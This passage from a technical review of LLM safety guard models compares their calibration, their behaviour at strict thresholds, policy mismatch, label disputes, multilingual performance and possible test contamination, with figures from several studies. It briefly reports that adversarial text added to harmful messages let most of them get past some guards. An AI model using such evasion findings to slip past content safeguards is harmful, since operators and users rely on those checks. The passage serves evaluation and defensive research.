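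Hu tested this by removing each model's least confident verdicts, as if they had been handed to a person, and measuring the error rate among the rest. These are some of the results for general-purpose models on all seven datasets.

| Model | ECE | Error rate, no review | Least confident 20% reviewed | Least confident 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.6% | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
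| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7% | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8% | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.7% | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |

OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B have almost the same ECE, but reviewing half of the verdicts cut Qwen's error rate on the rest by about two thirds and OLMo's by less than a quarter. Gemma is worse calibrated than OLMo but benefited much more from review. Temperature scaling can't improve OLMo's result because it doesn't change the order of the confidences.

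For the dedicated guards, Hu reports the average error rate as the operator accepts more and more verdicts, starting with the most confident. This was 6.9% for WildGuard, 8.3% for Aegis, 9.4% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.4% for ShieldGemma, compared with an average of 14.0% for general-purpose models. Confidence is therefore a reasonable way to choose cases for review with the first three guards, but reviewing even a fifth of a million prompts would still require people to make 200,000 decisions.

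Review based on confidence also misses the guard's confident errors. Qualcomm researchers Pinneri and Louizos reworded chatbot replies while trying to keep the meaning the same (*Guarding the Meaning*, 2025). In one example, a guard gave one refusal a 98% probability of being "safe" and a differently worded one 41%.

At least one rewording changed the verdict on 50% of the replies that Llama Guard 3 8B had confidently rated unsafe, but on only 0.25% of those it had confidently rated safe. A small language model wrote the rewordings and checked them for changes in meaning, so it may have missed some. Pinneri and Louizos also report that training guards to give consistent verdicts cut expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 40%, but they were testing their own method.

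Some commercial guards give a verdict without a probability. In *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict is correct, and tested each predictor on datasets not used to train it. The predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of at least 20.6%, but they were useful for ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be correct. With the best predictor for each guard, an operator could accept 24% to 36% of the verdicts at an error rate of 10%, compared with 33% to 44% if they accepted every verdict. Many of the test items were jailbreaks or hidden instructions, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.

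### Reasoning guards at strict thresholds

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This can make them more accurate overall but less useful to an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, a 2025 study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a guard and ran it with and without reasoning on nine test sets. With reasoning, at the usual threshold, the model caught 76.9% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When they raised the threshold until it flagged at most 1% of harmless items, it caught 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning and 40.0% without.

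If 10,000 of a million prompts are harmful, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 9,900 false alarms. At these recall rates, the guard would catch about 4,000 of the harmful prompts without reasoning and 1,380 with it. The exact rates are uncertain on the smaller test sets. One has only 126 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allows a single false alarm.

The loss occurs because reasoning pushes the scores towards 0 and 1. Chegini and colleagues stopped the model after each word of its reasoning and recorded the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, that probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. Once many harmless items have scores close to 1, a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes most of the harmful items.

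*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning guard for text and images were at 0 or 1. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. The same paper presents a rival guard without reasoning and reports that its ECE is 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling.

Reasoning doesn't always make calibration worse. In Safety-Flag, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason had an ECE of 10.9%, compared with 36.8% for the original. It also made far fewer errors, which leaves less room for overconfidence. But Hu didn't test the model at a strict false-alarm limit, where Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning did harm.

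Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is not a good substitute for reading its scores. Chegini and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a general-purpose reasoning model, at the 1% limit. It caught 30.6% of harmful items when they used its scores with reasoning switched off, but 10.0% when they used its stated confidence, and none on several datasets. Models tend to give the same few numbers, so a small change in the threshold affects many items. Hu found that stated confidence was better calibrated than the scores for all six general-purpose models, but worse at picking out errors.

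Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at the 1% limit, but the model still did better without reasoning. Averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning worked well for detecting false statements in chatbot answers. They didn't report testing this on harmful content, and it requires running the model twice.

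## Why does the same guard score well on one dataset and badly on another?

A guard model's score depends on how closely the dataset matches the guard's policy and training data. A guard can score badly because the dataset labels some content as harmful that its policy allows, or because the text is unfamiliar, such as text in another language. Its score can also be higher than it would be elsewhere if the dataset closely resembles its training data. These causes often occur together, and only a few tests come close to separating them.

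### When the policy and the labels differ

Policy mismatch is a difference between what a guard is built to forbid and what a dataset labels as unsafe. For example, ShieldGemma's policy has four categories, while the BeaverTails dataset labels 14 types of harm. In Hu's test, ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, but its own policy may allow many of them.

Bassani and Sanchez gave Mistral-7B the text of MD-Judge's policy without changing the model. MD-Judge is Mistral-7B with extra training, so this helps to separate the effect of the policy from that of the training. The table shows F1 scores.

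| Test data | Mistral-7B, standard policy | Mistral-7B, MD-Judge's policy | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled English prompts | 0.804 | 0.856 | 0.861 |
| ToxicChat | 0.415 | 0.671 | 0.816 |
| BeaverTails | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.887 |
| HarmfulQA conversations | 0.648 | 0.427 | 0.676 |

The new policy closed about nine tenths of the gap between the two models on the pooled prompts. Mistral-7B improved on 26 of the 28 English prompt datasets and did better than MD-Judge on 14 of them.

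MD-Judge still did better on six of the eight conversation datasets, so the extra training may help more with replies than with prompts. It also kept a lead of about 0.15 on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, but its training data included material from both.

The two policies cover much of the same content but differ in wording and structure, so the gains could have come from those differences rather than from important categories missing from Mistral's standard policy. The new policy also made some results worse. On one set of 390 harmful questions, Mistral's recall fell from 81% to 57%.

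### Llama Guard 4 and profanity

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples and found that Llama Guard 4 caught only 33.3% of the harmful ones, compared with about two thirds in other tests. The next table compares Llama Guard 4's recall in each category with the policy in Meta's model card, as copied on Hugging Face.

| Category in the test | Recall | Closest category in Llama Guard 4's policy |
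|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 81.5% | Suicide and self-harm |
| Violence | 80.7% | Violent crimes |
| Health misinformation | 57.4% | Specialised advice (partial match) |
| Hate speech | 32.8% | Hate |
| Sexual content | 29.7% | Sexual content |
| Threats | 20.5% | None by that name |
| Harassment | 18.6% | None by that name |
| Profanity | 12.1% | None |

Llama Guard 4 did worst on the three categories not listed in its policy. It is following that policy when it allows a sentence that merely contains a swear word.

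Policy mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because recall was also low on hate speech and sexual content, which the policy does cover. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, which takes its policy from the prompt, caught only 8.6% of the profanity even though Harsh and colleagues gave it policies for the test's own categories.

The labels are probably part of the problem. About 85% of the samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings with scores from the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. Harsh and colleagues labelled a sample unsafe if any of its seven scores was above 0.5. Bassani and Sanchez left RealToxicityPrompts out of GuardBench because of its automatic labels.

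More than half of the RealToxicityPrompts samples score between 0.4 and 0.6, so a small change in the cut-off changes many labels. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 reduces the number of unsafe samples in this dataset from 31,583 to 7,562, and Llama Guard 4's overall recall rises to 50.0%. Each score is an average for the opening and the text that followed it, but the test covered only the openings.

Across the test's four sources, Llama Guard 4's recall was 22% on RealToxicityPrompts, 63% on BeaverTails, 92% on HarmBench and 93% on StrongREJECT. The last two consist of plainly harmful requests, which are much closer to what Meta designed the guard to catch.

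The test's ranking of the guards is also unreliable. About 55% of the samples are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 guards. It would also come first by recall, which Harsh and colleagues use to rank the guards because they consider misses worse than false alarms.

Qwen3Guard came first, with a recall of 84.0%, because Harsh and colleagues counted its third label, "controversial", as unsafe. If that label counts as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall falls to 46.8% and its rank to tenth. Its false-alarm rate, calculated from recall and precision, falls from 46% to 7%. An operator setting up the guard also has to choose how to treat this label.

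### Disputed labels

Careful labelling doesn't remove all doubt about what counts as harmful. GuardBench includes DICES, a dataset built to study how people differ in judging whether a chatbot is safe. On the version where half the conversations are unsafe, no guard had an F1 above 0.342, about half of what a guard would get by flagging everything.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, used three general-purpose models to relabel 32,460 items from nine datasets. All three gave the same answer on only 62% of the items, and human annotators decided the rest. Answers counted as the same only if they matched on the exact categories of harm as well as on whether the item was unsafe, so the models disagreed less often about safety alone.

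Models agree more with existing labels when the question is simpler and the policy is explicit. Hu had two models relabel 150 items as "flag" or "do not flag", using the policy of the dataset each item came from. Their agreement with the existing labels was 0.89 and 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Rules for particular fields

Policy mismatch is likely to be greater when an operator has to enforce specialised rules, such as those of a bank or a school. To build the POLY-GUARD dataset, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields. They used language models to write messages that broke the rules and harmless messages on the same topics. This dataset is different from PolyGuard, the guard model that Wu and colleagues tested.

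Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.835 on cybersecurity and between 0.62 and 0.66 on social media. On rules from the EU AI Act, its F1 was 0.05 because it caught only 3.8% of the harmful items. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B had an F1 of 0.68 on the AI Act and 0.90 on finance. About half of the items are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.67.

Newer versions of Llama Guard weren't always better. Llama Guard 2 scored 0.48 on the AI Act, far above Llama Guard 4. But on the rules of Meta's Instagram, the average rose from 0.29 for the first Llama Guard to 0.61 for Llama Guard 4, possibly because Meta has brought the guard closer to its own rules over time.

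POLY-GUARD is only partly independent, because some of its authors work at Virtue AI, a guard vendor. None of the 19 guards they tested is a Virtue AI product.

Some low scores may come from how the testers ran a guard. MD-Judge did well on GuardBench, but in POLY-GUARD its original version scored below 0.1 in seven of the eight fields, while its successor scored at least 0.56 in all of them. Scores that low look more like the result of a problem with the input format than of a difference in policy.

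Guards can be very sensitive to prompt format. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five guards with seven prompt templates each. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% on the same test prompts, while Qwen3Guard 8B's varied by only one percentage point.

### Can an operator put the right policy in the prompt?

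Some guards accept any policy in the prompt, which should let an operator avoid policy mismatch. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The easiest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions and averages 29 rules. The hardest policies have about 33 rules based on invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training.

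The model had to list every rule that the conversation broke. The table shows how often the list was exactly right.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

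These scores are low partly because a single error makes the whole list wrong. Suppose a model judges each rule correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent. It would get all 16 rules right in 52% of cases (0.96^16) and all 29 right in 31%. The longer list could therefore explain most of GPT-5.5's drop from 54.0% to 35.3%. With 33 rules, this hypothetical model would be right in 26% of cases, twice GPT-5.5's actual score, so the invented concepts seem to have made the task harder in addition to the longer list.

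GPT-OSS-Safeguard's fall to 2.0% is much too large for list length to explain. Its score rose to 42.3% when Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time, with the relevant context for each. The guard could apply many of the rules individually but struggled with the full policy. Checking rules one by one might help, but it would mean running the guard about 29 times per conversation.

Errors in the labels may also have lowered the scores. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote of three models decided which rules each conversation broke. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the models more than 90% of the time, but even a few wrong labels per hundred would make many of the lists of broken rules impossible to match.

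### Unfamiliar text

Translation changes the text but keeps the meaning and the labels the same, so it is a good way to test how unfamiliar text affects a guard. GuardBench includes about 31,000 translated prompts in each language. The table shows F1 scores on these prompts.

| Guard | English | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 0.861 | 0.683 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.721 |
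| Llama Guard | 0.816 | 0.718 | 0.714 | 0.708 | 0.734 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.828 | 0.728 | 0.734 | 0.732 | 0.759 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0.850 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.819 | 0.832 |

MD-Judge was the best guard in English but the worst of these four in every other language. In German it scored below 0.76, which a guard would get by flagging every prompt. Poor translations may account for some of the loss, although native speakers rated a sample of about 100 prompts per language above four out of five on average.

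Llama Guard Defensive's F1 fell much less than the first Llama Guard's, probably because its policy is stricter. When 61% of the prompts are harmful, a guard that flags most doubtful prompts can keep a high F1 even if it is worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Bassani and Sanchez don't report false-alarm rates for the translations, so Llama Guard Defensive's advantage may not hold on ordinary traffic.

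Attackers can also make a message unfamiliar on purpose. Kang and colleagues took harmful messages that five guards had all flagged and added text designed to mislead a guard. Granite Guardian 5B then let through 93% of them on average, and WildGuard let through 20%. The harmful content and the rules hadn't changed, so policy mismatch can't explain these misses.

### Training data that resemble the test

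Guards do better on data similar to their training data, as GuardBench's ToxicChat scores showed. In the extreme case, called contamination, the training data include the test items.

While developing a rival guard, Mo and colleagues measured how training on data similar to the test data affects a guard's score. They trained existing guards on part of their relabelled dataset and tested them on other items from the same sources. The training raised Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 from 0.70 to 0.90 on those items, but the retrained guard scored 0.66 on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, which were excluded from the training. Retrained Qwen3Guard 8B scored 0.91 on the training sources and 0.37 on the two excluded datasets.

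The two unfamiliar datasets contain a smaller share of harmful items, which explains part of these falls, but not all of Qwen3Guard's. Its accuracy and F1 imply that the harmful items it caught made up 5.4% of the unfamiliar data. The figure for Llama Guard 3 is 14.9%, so at least that share of the data must be harmful, and Qwen3Guard's recall was at most 37%. By the same calculation, its recall on the familiar sources was at least 83%.

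### Did public test prompts leak into training?

Young looked for signs of contamination by comparing 1,300 prompts from public datasets with 145 new prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

These falls are misleading because about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guard that passes almost everything gets most harmless prompts right, so it will look better on the public set. The effect of the different mix can be removed with this formula:

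accuracy = h × recall + (1 − h) × specificity

Here h is the share of harmful prompts, and specificity is the share of harmless prompts that the guard passes. Young reports a single specificity for each guard, which is 97.3% for Llama Guard 3 8B. If that figure holds for both sets, Llama Guard 3's recall is 22% on the public prompts (from 51.1 = 0.615 × recall + 0.385 × 97.3) and 19% on the new ones.

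| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Most of Llama Guard 3 8B's apparent decline was due to the mix of prompts. The remaining three points are well within Young's margin of error of about eight points for the new set. Llama Guard's recall was low even on the public prompts, probably because 700 of the 800 harmful ones are jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 still lost between 39 and 61 points.

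Young cautions that this doesn't prove contamination. The guards may instead have learned to recognise the style of public test prompts, or the new prompts may be harder. Young also acknowledges that the new prompts may be biased towards kinds of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

The 135 new prompts labelled harmful may also not all be harmful. Young describes some as boundary cases, and some of the published examples could come from people with legitimate reasons for asking. The annotators agreed closely (kappa 0.89), but this only shows that they applied similar standards. A guard with a narrower policy could correctly pass some of these prompts, so part of the remaining fall may be due to policy mismatch.
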